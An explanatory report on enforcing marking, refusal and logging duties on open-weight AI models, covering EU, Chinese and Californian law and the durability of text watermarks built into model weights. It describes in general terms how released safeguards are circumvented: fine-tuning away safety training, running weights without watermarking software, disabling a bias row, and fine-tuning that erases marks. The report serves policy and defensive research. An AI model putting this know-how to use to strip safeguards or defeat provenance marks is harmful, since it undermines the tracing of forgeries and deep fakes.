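# Can Labelling, Refusal and Logging Duties Be Enforced on Open-Weight AI Models?

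## What the duties assume and what an open release changes

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone may download and run on a machine they choose. The download consists of the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Companies and hobbyists use open-weight models to write text, generate pictures and imitate voices, often without contact with the developer.

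Governments have begun to impose output duties on AI, which are legal duties about what a model produces or how its operator records its use. A marking duty requires a machine-readable sign that an AI made the output. An image service can meet it by writing a signed record of origin into every picture file. A refusal duty forbids certain outputs, so the service must refuse, for example, to undress the person in an uploaded photograph. A logging duty requires a record of use. The service can store the time, account and prompt for each request, so that an investigator who finds a forged picture can trace the request behind it.

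A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can meet all of these duties with ordinary engineering. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without that company. Which duties can still be enforced, and against whom, then depends on what the download contains.

### Weights, models and systems

Training sets a model's weights once, at great expense. Inference, which is running the trained model to produce an output, happens with every request and costs very little by comparison. Inference does not change the weights, so a weights file contains no record of how anyone has used it.

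A model is only the weights and the means of computing with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "system" only for one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. An image app is a system that contains the weights, a program that loads them, a box for the prompt, perhaps a filter that checks the prompt, and a database of accounts. Developers can put some safeguards in either the model or the surrounding software. For example, they can train the model to refuse a request or have the software block it. A watermark (a hidden signal in the output) can also come from the weights or from the program that runs them, but a log can only come from the system. When a developer publishes weights, every copy includes the safeguards built into them, and everything else depends on the software that the next person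 uses.

"Open source" is often the wrong name for such a release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers who call a model open share the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. A licence may also restrict use. Downloadable weights are what matter for output duties, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model, whatever the licence permits.

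Many models used to be too large for home computers, but quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, has made size less of a barrier. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), an image model from the German company Black Forest Labs, has 5.6 billion weights. They take up 11.2 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight and 5.6 gigabytes at one byte. A compressed version runs on a home graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and a mid-range card produces a picture in under nine seconds.

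### How people alter a model after release

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, which changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. Fine-tuning can teach a model a minority language or undo its safety training, as Bengio and colleagues note.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people train an adapter instead. The usual kind is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small matrices to selected layers. *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRA as training only those additions. For example, a layer might have a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all. The LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two smaller tables, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), with 131,072 numbers in total. The layer then computes with W + BA. The adapter can therefore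 change how the whole layer behaves with less than one per cent as many numbers as W, and people can share it as a small file.

Anyone can add an adapter's update BA to the base weights W and save the sum as a self-contained model. This makes adapters harder to police, because the merged model still works if the adapter file is deleted. *Pramana* (2026) fine-tuned language models on a classical Indian school of logic and released the results both as a small adapter that needs the base model and as a merged model, with a four-bit version for ordinary processors. People also merge whole models, most simply by taking a weighted average of their weights.

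*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) counts hundreds of thousands of LoRAs on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on the site into family trees, in which one IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations. A derivative's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30 per cent of derivatives carried automatically generated text. A warning or condition written by the first developer may therefore not reach the person who ends up running the model.

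### Four powers behind the duties

The three duties assume four powers. Someone must run the model, because a filter or mark outside the weights works only if the software that produces the output applies it. Someone must be able to change or withdraw the model, or flaws found after release will remain. Someone must see prompts and outputs to log them. And someone must know the user, at least by account, for a log to lead to a person or a ban to keep someone out.

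The operator of a closed chatbot has all four. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) found that many of the risk protocols in an earlier set made this assumption, relying on the developer to control access, monitor use or reverse a release. Their own organisation, the AI safety group Concordia AI, had helped to write that set. Their revision for open models lists the absence of enforceable labelling among the risks of releasing weights, because people can run the model locally without marking software and can remove or get round marks that the weights carry. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the framework, so the judgement does not come from opponents of open release. The judgement is general, though, and the work needed to remove marks varies with the technique.

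An open release transfers the four powers to other people, in different combinations. This is easiest to see by following one model.

### One image model, from developer to private user

Black Forest Labs, the company behind the Klein model, released its FLUX.2 family of image models in late 2025. It offers the [pro] version as a hosted service and keeps the weights private. Anyone can download the 32 billion weights of the [dev] version for non-commercial use.

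On its own [pro] service, Black Forest Labs holds all four powers and uses them. According to the model card (the public description of a model) for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the company filters prompts, uploaded pictures and finished images, attaches signed metadata about their origin, and may ban users who repeatedly break its rules. With [dev], its direct control ends at publication. Before release, it filtered the training data and fine-tuned the model to suppress sexual images of children and of people who have not consented, and those measures are built into the weights. The input and output filters are in the accompanying code, as is the invisible watermark, which the company describes as "an option". The licence requires users to apply filters or manual review, and the company may randomly check deployers, but only those it knows about. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open,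 and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that others can run the company's open models without its oversight and that the company cannot fully withdraw a flawed one.

The weights go next to Hugging Face. Visitors to the official page must log in, agree to share contact details and accept the licence before they can download. Hugging Face can close or delete the page, and it knows which account took the file. It does not run the downloaded copy or see a single prompt, and the account that downloads a file may not belong to the person who uses it. (Hugging Face also lets people run models on its site, and there it has the powers of a host.)

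Modifiers also distribute versions of the model. One account offers a compressed copy, *flux2 dev*, with a note that refers users to the original and its licence. The copy's page has shown 1,366,729 downloads in a month, against 223,253 on the developer's own page. Some downloads come from automated systems, but a ratio of six to one suggests that most copies did not come from the official page, with its form. A modifier can change or withdraw its own version, but it doesn't see users' prompts or know who writes them. A copy of the weights also doesn't include the developer's filter code. The official card itself directs users to two other programs, ComfyUI and Diffusers, so the filters and marks a user gets depend on the program and its settings.

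An inference host, which runs open models on its own machines for customers, brings most of the powers back under one company. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare added FLUX.2 [dev] to its service in November 2025, as Cloudflare announced in *Partnering with Black Forest Labs to bring FLUX.2 [dev] to Workers AI* (2025). A host runs the model, can swap or remove its copy, and handles every prompt and picture. It knows its customers by their accounts, but those customers are often other businesses, so the host may not know who is using the model.

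If anyone knows who that person is, it is usually the maker of the application. According to the developer, Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft all build on FLUX models (movetheneedle.news, *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation*, 2026). An application maker sees what its users ask for and can add its own label, filter or log. If it rents the model from a host, it cannot alter the weights, though it can stop using them. If it runs the weights itself, it has all four powers, as the developer does on its own [pro] service.

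The last case is a private user with the weights on a home computer. The 32 billion weights would take 64 gigabytes at 16 bits but take 16 gigabytes at four bits, and the official model card includes a recipe for running the four-bit version on a high-end gaming graphics card. To save memory, the recipe sends the prompt to a remote server, which turns the text into numbers that the image model can use. The user chooses this set-up and can avoid the remote server by using a smaller model or more memory. On a fully local set-up, the user runs the model, can change it with an adapter, and is the only person who sees the prompts or knows who wrote them. The private user therefore has all four powers, and may also be the person a refusal duty was meant to stop.

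Nobody can recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face or a similar site can remove the model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for many casual bad actors, but a motivated one can find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. Tse and colleagues observe that a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. The operator of a closed model can also fix it for every user at once, while the developer of an open model publishes a better version and hopes that people switch.

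### Three senses of "enforced"

People who argue about whether a duty "can be enforced" on open models often mean different things by "enforced", and the answer depends on which meaning they use.

In one sense, a duty is enforceable if the law places it on a person or firm that an authority can identify and reach. It is easy to find Black Forest Labs or Cloudflare but hard to find the person behind an anonymous account that posts an adapter, and a hobbyist may fall outside a law's scope altogether. Borders make enforcement harder still. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open models a shared international interest, because the risks spread across countries irreversibly once the weights are out.

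A duty can also be enforceable in the sense that somebody can detect a breach. This is fairly simple with a hosted service, where an inspector can open an account, ask for some pictures, check them for the mark, try a forbidden request and demand to see the log. When a model runs on a private machine, the inspector has nothing to sample. An unmarked picture on a social network does not prove much either, because the inspector also needs to know that it should have been marked. It could be a photograph, or come from a model whose operator had no duty to mark its output.

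The remaining sense is that the output changes, and whether it does depends on who is using the model. Tse and colleagues sort users into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the original developer. They add that the groups help one another. One capable team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download without any skill. After that, it matters less how hard the safeguards were to remove. Still, even filters that anyone could switch off can prevent accidents and deter people who will not go to the trouble, so a duty may change what most people produce while having little effect on a determined minority.

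How much that minority matters depends on the duty. If nearly all AI pictures carried a mark, the mark would be useful to a search engine or a newspaper archive even though forgers removed it. It would be close to useless against the forgers, and might help them if people came to assume that unmarked pictures were real. A refusal duty can tolerate fewer exceptions, because a single copy of the model with its refusals removed is enough for everyone who wants the forbidden output and knows where to find the file.

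## Who must mark the output of an open model

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required whoever supplies a finished AI system to mark its output. A developer that publishes only a weights file has no such duty, however many people make pictures with it. China and California assign the duty differently, but in all three places it depends largely on exactly what someone released and under whose name.

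### Marks from providers, labels from deployers

Article 50(2) places the marking duty on providers. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under their own name, for money or for free. If the system generates audio, images, video or text, the provider must ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and is detectable as artificial. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the state of the art.

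The labelling duty in Article 50(4) applies to deployers, who use a system under their own authority. They must disclose deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-made images, sound or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An AI-made image of a cartoon dragon needs the provider's hidden mark but no visible label, because it is not a deep fake.

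The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) gives official guidance on both duties. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission approved the guidelines' content on 20 July 2026, but under its covering document, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only from formal adoption, which had to wait for the translations. The duties took effect on 2 August regardless. By 5 November the Commission had posted the translations and described the guidelines as adopted on its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

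People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity have no labelling duty under the Act. The Commission reads this exclusion broadly, and its examples include someone who makes deep fakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. The exclusion does not apply to people who earn regular income from the activity or act on behalf of a business. It also covers only the duties of deployers, so a family that puts a deep fake on its Christmas card need not label it, but the provider of the system must still have marked it.

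Social networks are not deployers either when they only pass on content that others made. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act does not require it.

National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules, but the Commission's AI Office takes over when one company supplies both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Anyone affected by a breach may complain. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. That is modest compared with the cost of building and maintaining a good watermark, though an authority can also act against the system itself.

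The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that an amendment gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems already on the market before 2 August. The extension covered only marking, so deployers had to label deep fakes from August. Nobody has to go back and mark output produced before 2 August.

A host could meet the December deadline by updating its own servers, but the provider of a downloadable program could not replace the copies people already had.

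### Why an open licence makes no difference

Article 2(12) of the Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except for prohibited practices, high-risk systems and anything that falls under Article 50, which contains the marking duty. Someone who publishes a free, open-source image app therefore has the same marking duty as a company that sells one. William Fry, an Irish law firm, reads the guidelines the same way.

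Bare models are outside Article 50 for a different reason, which is that it applies to systems. Under a recital of the Act (one of the explanatory statements before its articles), a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Commission concludes that Article 50 does not cover free and open-source components, including models, software and tools, unless they are themselves a system. It concludes that providers of general-purpose and other generative models are outside Article 50 too, but encourages them to build in marking to help those who use their models.

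The licence therefore hardly matters for either models or systems. For example, the licence of FLUX.2 [dev] forbids commercial use, so the model is not open source in the Act's sense, which requires that people can freely use, modify and redistribute the software. Black Forest Labs therefore could not rely on the exclusion for open-source components, but it does not need to for the weights alone, because Article 50 does not cover models.

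What counts as a system is less clear. Developers seldom publish a weights file on its own. The code that accompanies FLUX.2 [dev], with its optional watermark, lets a user with some skill make pictures by typing commands. Such code falls between a weights file, which is plainly not a system, and a web page with a prompt box, which plainly is. The Commission's wording does not settle whether example code counts, because it excludes only components that do not constitute a system "in part or in whole". Read literally, the rule could cover many components, since every component is part of some system. A more natural reading is that the exclusion ends when the download already works as a product. Until a court or an authority decides such a case, a cautious developer would switch the watermark on by default in its example code.

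### When a modifier becomes the provider

Many of the models people run have been modified by someone other than the original developer, so the law has to specify who counts as the provider. The Commission gives the example of a company that modifies a generative system another provider has already put on the market, for instance by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name. That company becomes the provider of the new system, and the first provider stays responsible for the original.

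The example has no minimum amount of modification. Whether a firm is a provider depends on the finished product and the name on it. A firm that trains a small adapter on a few hundred product photographs and launches the result as its own image service is a provider. A firm that builds a service on bare weights without altering them is also a provider, because it has developed a system. A company that only uses a ready-made system in its existing work is a deployer.

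A separate test determines who counts as the provider of a general-purpose *model*, a role with its own duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a third of 10²⁵ for one that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Training an adapter normally takes a tiny fraction of either amount.

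Someone can meet one test without meeting the other. The firm with the product photographs is far below the computing threshold, so it has no duties as a model provider, but it must mark every picture its service makes. A laboratory that retrained a model with half the computing power used to train the original, and published only the new weights, would take on a model provider's duties but would not have to mark anything.

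A system provider may rely on a mark from the model's developer or a specialist company, but it remains responsible for the result. If it has fine-tuned the model, it has to check that the mark still works.

### How marks in the weights dropped out of the Code

The Act does not specify how to mark output. The details are in the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted for the Commission. For a time, the Code seemed likely to go beyond the Act and bind developers who publish weights.

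The first draft of the transparency code, Bontcheva's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), required any signatory that released open weights to train a mark into them. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's commentary, dates the draft to 17 December 2025. A separate measure in the draft required signatories that provide generative models of any kind to have marking in place before release. This was meant to help anyone who built a system on the weights, since a mark trained into them comes with every download.

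The legal difficulty was that the Act puts no marking duty on models. Slaughter and May, another law firm, observed that the draft imposed obligations at the level of the model, whereas the Act imposes them at the level of the system. The second draft, which Covington (2026) dates to 5 March 2026, dropped the requirement and only "encouraged" model providers to mark. In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explained that they had made the elements of the first draft that went beyond the Act voluntary. That explanation concerns the scope of the law, so it is no evidence that the drafters thought marks in weights unworkable.

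The change moved the work of marking output to companies that build on the models. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) pointed out that these companies could no longer assume a model would come with a watermark, though they might still demand one by contract. A large customer can do that, but someone who downloads free weights from a public page has nobody to negotiate with.

The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 10 June 2026) uses "encouraged", which it defines as purely voluntary, only for marking at the model level. The first draft listed training as one of the moments at which a signatory might embed a watermark. The final text instead gives two examples, adding the watermark after the system has made the content and introducing it during inference, which it calls "model watermarking". Neither requires a watermark in the weights.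 Software that runs the model can add the second kind, so a user who runs the weights with other software may never produce it.

For systems, the Code generally requires two layers of marking on images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs:

- Metadata that records whether AI made or altered the content, with a digital signature and a time stamp.
- An imperceptible watermark within the content itself, as a back-up for when the metadata goes missing.

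Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark. Signatories may also keep fingerprints or logs of output, but those alone do not satisfy the Code. Signatories must offer a free detector for each mark, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use of a costly detector. They must also make their watermark detectors interoperable to some degree by 2 February 2027.

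The first layer becomes less reliable once a system leaves its provider's servers, because a digital signature proves where a file came from only while the signing key stays secret. A hosted service keeps the key on its own machines. A program that signs pictures on the user's computer must either contain the key, which a determined user can extract and use to sign anything, or fetch a signature from a server, which rules out offline use. The Code requires signatories to protect their keys except where the deployment does not permit it, and gives local deployment as the example. A locally run system can therefore follow the Code even though anyone might have forged its signatures, so identifying its output depends mostly on the watermark.

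Signatories must use their terms or documentation to prohibit the removal of metadata marks, with a lighter rule for open licences, but they "recognise that downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed". They also undertake not to market tools whose purpose is to defeat marks, though this does not bind non-signatories.

On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories to the Code of Practice on Transparency, 103 of which had signed the section for providers. They include Black Forest Labs, Mistral and Meta, all of which have published open weights. In July, Reinisch (2026), Meta's head of public policy in Europe, announced the company's decision in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Stability AI and xAI, which have also published open weights, are not on the list.

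Authorities will concentrate on whether a signatory has followed the Code, while a provider that has not signed should expect to explain its own method and answer more requests for information. Authorities may also count adherence in a signatory's favour when they set a fine. These are good reasons to sign for a company that runs an image service, but they offer little to a developer that publishes only weights, because it has no marking duty to prove it has met. Such a developer may still sign to show its customers that its marking solution meets the Act's standard.

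### One image model under EU law

If a European company trains an image model and uploads the weights to a public repository with a page of description, it has placed a model on the market but not a system. If the model is general-purpose, the company must provide some documentation, but Article 50 does not require marks on the pictures that other people make with it.

A month later the company wraps the same weights in a desktop program with a prompt box, which makes it the provider of a generative system. The program must mark its pictures and the company must make a detector available, even though the program is free and its source code is public. Some user will probably delete the line of code that adds the watermark. The guidelines require the provider to build marking into the system it places on the market, so the company has a good argument that it has complied. The argument would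 be weaker if the watermark had been off by default, because the provider must ensure that outputs carry a mark.

Next, a software firm downloads the bare weights, fine-tunes them on pictures of furniture and sells shops a service that places sofas in photographs of living rooms. The firm is the provider of its own system and must mark the pictures, even if the developer supplied the model without a watermark. The shops are deployers and must add a visible label if a picture amounts to a deep fake. If the firm had only posted its fine-tuned weights under an open licence, it would have released a component, and the marking duty would have fallen on whoever built a system with those weights.

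Finally, a hobbyist might run the weights at home, make a convincing fake photograph of the local mayor taking a bribe, and post it under a false name. If the hobbyist acts in a purely personal capacity, Article 50(4) does not apply and the picture needs no label, though defamation law and other rules still apply. A political consultant who made the same picture for a client would have to label it.

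Whether the hobbyist's picture should carry a hidden mark depends on the software that made it. If it came from the company's desktop program, the company had to build the mark in. But many hobbyists assemble their own set-up from free parts, with weights from one place, an adapter from another and a general-purpose program such as ComfyUI to run them. If each part is an open-source component, it is hard to identify a provider. One could argue that the hobbyist is the provider, since the Act also covers a system that someone develops and puts into service for their own use, and the exclusion for private activity protects only deployers. However, the Commission's example of such a provider is a company or other organisation that builds a chatbot in-house, and a prosecution of a hobbyist on this theory seems unlikely.

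There is a sensible case for applying the marking duty to AI systems rather than models. The duty then falls on whoever controls the software and can switch marking on, and a researcher who publishes a model is not responsible for what strangers build with it. The drawback is that the developer of the weights, usually the easiest party to find, has no obligation, and the person with the most freedom to misuse them may have none either. Article 50 does reach the companies that turn open models into products, and these probably account for a large share of the AI pictures that ordinary people see.

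### China's chain of labels

China spreads the duty to mark AI output over more parties. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies, took effect on 1 September 2025. As in EU law, the duties start with companies that offer AI generation as a service. These companies must put hidden information in the file's metadata, including a sign that the content is synthetic, the provider's name or code, and a reference number. They must also add a visible or audible label where the content could confuse or mislead the public, as with cloned voices and generated faces.

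When app stores review an app, they must ask whether it generates content with AI and, if so, check its labelling materials. Social networks and other platforms must then examine the metadata of what users upload. If they find a hidden label, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the user declares that AI made the content, they must describe it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must describe the content as suspected of being AI-generated. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, only encourages platforms to preserve marks.

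China also requires anyone who posts AI-generated content on a public platform to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. The hobbyist with the picture of the mayor would have no labelling duty in the EU but would break the rules in China.

China's rules cover private users of open models, but hobbyists who break them are hard to catch. The Measures place no duty on a developer who only publishes weights, and a picture made with home-built software reaches the platform with no metadata. The platform must then rely on the user to declare the picture, which they have every reason not to do, or on its own ability to recognise AI pictures. The rules should work better against the careless majority, who use an ordinary app and post the result unaltered.

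### California's large providers

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, is narrower. It applies to a "covered provider", meaning a person who creates, codes or otherwise produces a generative AI system that has more than a million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in the state. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's duties began.

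A covered provider must put a hidden "latent disclosure" in the images, video and audio that its system creates. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. The provider must also offer users the option of a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. The duty does not cover text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

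Two features of this law could matter more for open models than anything in Article 50. First, it defines a generative AI system as an artificial intelligence that can generate synthetic content, with no separate category for models, so a developer who publishes capable weights may have produced a "system" in California but released only a model in the EU. Second, it applies to whoever produced the system and does not limit the disclosure to copies that the producer runs. On that reading, a developer with enough users would need a mark that survives release. The legislature clearly expected systems to be passed on to others, since a covered provider must require its licensees to preserve the disclosure and revoke the licence of any that does not, and the 2025 amendment adds a duty for sites that host downloadable systems.

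The threshold of a million monthly users is hard to apply to open-weight models. A hosted service can count its accounts, but a developer of open weights can count only downloads from its own page. One user may download a model ten times, and a business may serve a million customers from one download. FLUX.2 [dev] would be well under the threshold if we counted only a month's downloads from its official page, but over it if we added those of a far more popular compressed copy. The developer did not publish that copy and does not know who uses it. The definition gives no method for counting users in such a case.

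California's threshold of a million monthly users excludes most modifiers. The firm with the furniture service would have to mark every picture from its first customer onward in the EU, but in California it would have no such duty as a provider in its own right until it passed the threshold.

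## Watermarks carried in the weights of text models

A text watermark is a slight bias in a model's choice of words, too small for a reader to notice but large enough for a detector to measure. Companies that run their own models add it with software as the model picks each word. People who download the weights can run them without that software, so researchers have looked for ways to build the bias into the weights. The model would then write marked text in any program. Such marks are voluntary under the EU's Code of Practice.

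Such a mark would suit an output duty well, because it would come with every download and an inspector could test the model on the day of its release. Whether this works depends on the mark's durability, meaning how well it survives changes to the weights.

### How a green list marks a text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the program that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a watermark that biases this draw. The program uses a secret key and the immediately preceding text to pick a share g of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as the "green list" for the next position. It then adds a small amount to the score of every green token. The list changes from position to position and looks random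 to anyone without the key.

Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 7.4. When many words would fit and the green tokens together have a 25 per cent chance, this boost raises their chance to about 71 per cent. When the model is almost certain of the next token, as in the middle of a famous quotation, the boost has almost no effect. The watermark is therefore weaker in a passage of computer code or arithmetic than in a passage of opinion, where the wording is freer.

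The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many of the T tokens are green. Unmarked text should contain about gT of them, and the detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (green count − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

The denominator is the standard deviation of the count, so z is the surplus measured in standard deviations. With a green share of a quarter, we expect an unmarked text of 200 tokens to contain 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text with 100 green tokens has a z of about 8.2, which fewer than one in a trillion unmarked texts would reach by chance. A text with 60 has a z of about 1.6, which roughly one unmarked text in twenty would reach.

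Detection depends on the length of the text as well as the strength of the watermark. If 30 per cent of the tokens are green, 200 tokens give the same z of 1.6, but 2,000 tokens give 5.2. A weakened watermark may therefore still be detectable in a long report but not in a short comment.

The detector's operator must choose a threshold. For 200-token texts, a threshold of 65 green tokens wrongly flags about 1 per cent of unmarked texts. Researchers fix this false positive rate, usually at 1 or 5 per cent, and report the true positive rate, the share of marked texts that the detector catches at that threshold.

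This kind of mark, called a generation-time watermark, depends on the program that draws the tokens. The program adds the boost after the weights have produced their scores, so anyone who has the weights can draw tokens from the raw scores instead, without cracking the key or altering the model. The watermark therefore appears only when people choose to run software that applies it.

### Building the bias into the weights

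Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained a model to write green-list text without the boost. In their method, distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model that runs with the boost on. The student trains either on the teacher's text or directly on the teacher's boosted probabilities. It has no access to the key, but its weights come to favour the same tokens in the same contexts as the teacher, so the ordinary green-list detector works on its output.

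Anyone who can build a model has the resources for this training. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) needed about four hours on four professional graphics cards to distil a green list into Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights.

Other researchers edit the weights directly, without training. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adds a small random number, drawn from a normal distribution, to the model's score for each token in its vocabulary. The detector adds up these numbers for the tokens in a text. The total stays near zero in ordinary text but rises above zero in marked text, because the model favours tokens with positive numbers. About 300 tokens are enough to detect the difference. The numbers are stored in an extra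 row at the end of the model, called a bias, which prominent open models lack. According to *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a user can disable that row.

GaussMark, which Adam Block, Ayush Sekhari and Alexander Rakhlin published in 2025, avoids this by adding the random noise to the model's existing weights. Its detector calculates how each altered weight would have to change to make a given text more likely. These changes tend to point in the same direction as the secret noise if the text came from the marked model, but not if it came from elsewhere. The calculation requires the model itself and takes more computing than counting tokens.

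*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) adds a second table to the model's output layer before release. The output layer is itself a table, which turns the model's internal summary of the text so far into a score for each token. The added table selects one of a fixed set of green lists based on the meaning of the passage, then raises the scores of the tokens on that list. The published file contains only the sum of the two tables, so the boost is part of the model's normal arithmetic and there is no separate step to leave out.

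Tying the lists to meaning helps the watermark survive rewording, because a paraphrase tends to produce the same lists. After another model paraphrased the output, the OpenStamp detector still identified 91 per cent of texts from Llama-2-7B and 79 per cent from Mistral-7B, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

The OpenStamp detector runs the text through both the marked model and the original and compares how likely each was to produce it. If the original gives a word a 10 per cent chance, the word counts as evidence for the mark if the marked model gives it 15 per cent, and against the mark if it gives it 7 per cent. The detector takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each word and averages these over the whole text. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a formal statistical test, because a typical score for unmarked text depends on who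 or what wrote it.

*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, August 2026) presents a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, a design that many recent models use. These models contain many small sub-networks, or experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. A secret seed selects three experts in the later layers and one green list. The method trains only those three experts to favour green tokens and then merges the changes into the weights. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the three experts are hidden among 1,020 candidates.

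To check a text, the owner runs it through the marked model, notes where the router used the secret experts, and counts the green tokens that follow. The detector then computes the green-list z-score, but uses an unmarked copy of the model to estimate how likely a green token was at each position, instead of assuming that a quarter of the tokens would be green by chance. A predictable word on the green list therefore adds little to the score.

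Across eight models, the detector caught 92.5 per cent of watermarked texts of 300 tokens and about half of those of 100 tokens, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Average scores on five standard tests of ability fell by 0.4 percentage points, but the score on a programming test fell by 1.8 points, probably because code leaves little choice of tokens.

The same work shows how easily a detector can flag unwatermarked text. Te Lintelo and colleagues first set the threshold using only text from the unmarked model, so that the detector would flag 1 per cent of it. In the test on OLMoE, an open model from the research institute AI2, the detector then wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent of human writing. They therefore had to set the threshold with four kinds of unwatermarked text, including human writing and the output of other models. Even then, the detector wrongly flagged up to 5.5 per cent of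 unwatermarked text from models that always pick the most likely token.

Some methods with similar names serve a different purpose. *SAME*, by Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), teaches a model to understand a private encoding of its vocabulary. An owner who suspects that another model is a copy can send it encoded questions and see whether it answers sensibly. This can show that a company has built its product on someone else's model. It doesn't mark the text the model writes, so it can't help a newspaper check whether a letter to the editor was written by AI.

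### Which changes the mark survives

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of these methods, before OpenStamp and the expert watermark existed. They marked Llama-2-7B in several ways, altered each marked model as ordinary users do, and had each altered model write 100 continuations, each 200 tokens long, of news-like articles. They measured the share of these texts that the watermark detector caught with its false positive rate set at 5 per cent.

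Compression had little effect on detection. The detector caught 99 per cent of texts from the model with the distilled green list before compression, and 98 or 99 per cent after quantization, even at four bits per weight. Pruning, which sets the less important weights to zero, left the rate at 98 per cent or more, even when half the weights were removed. Both techniques aim to keep the model's behaviour as close as possible to the original, and the watermark is part of that behaviour. In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (2026), Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard found that 8-bit quantization also left detection of OpenStamp practically unchanged.

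These watermarks usually survive compression, which is the most favourable finding for an output duty because many people run compressed copies at home. Someone who downloads a four-bit version of a marked model from a stranger's page and runs it with a program that has no watermarking code will in most cases still get marked text.

Further training is much more damaging. When Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary web text, detection of the distilled green list fell from 99 per cent to 35 per cent after 500 training steps and to 22 per cent after 2,500. GaussMark was detected slightly more often, at 48 and 29 per cent. Training a LoRA adapter on the same text did less damage, but detection of the distilled green list still fell to 76 and then 52 per cent.

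A detection rate of 22 per cent with 5 per cent false positives is close to useless. If an editor checks 1,000 letters written by people and 100 written by the altered model, the detector will flag about 50 of the human letters and 22 of the machine's, so more than two-thirds of the flagged letters will have been written by people.

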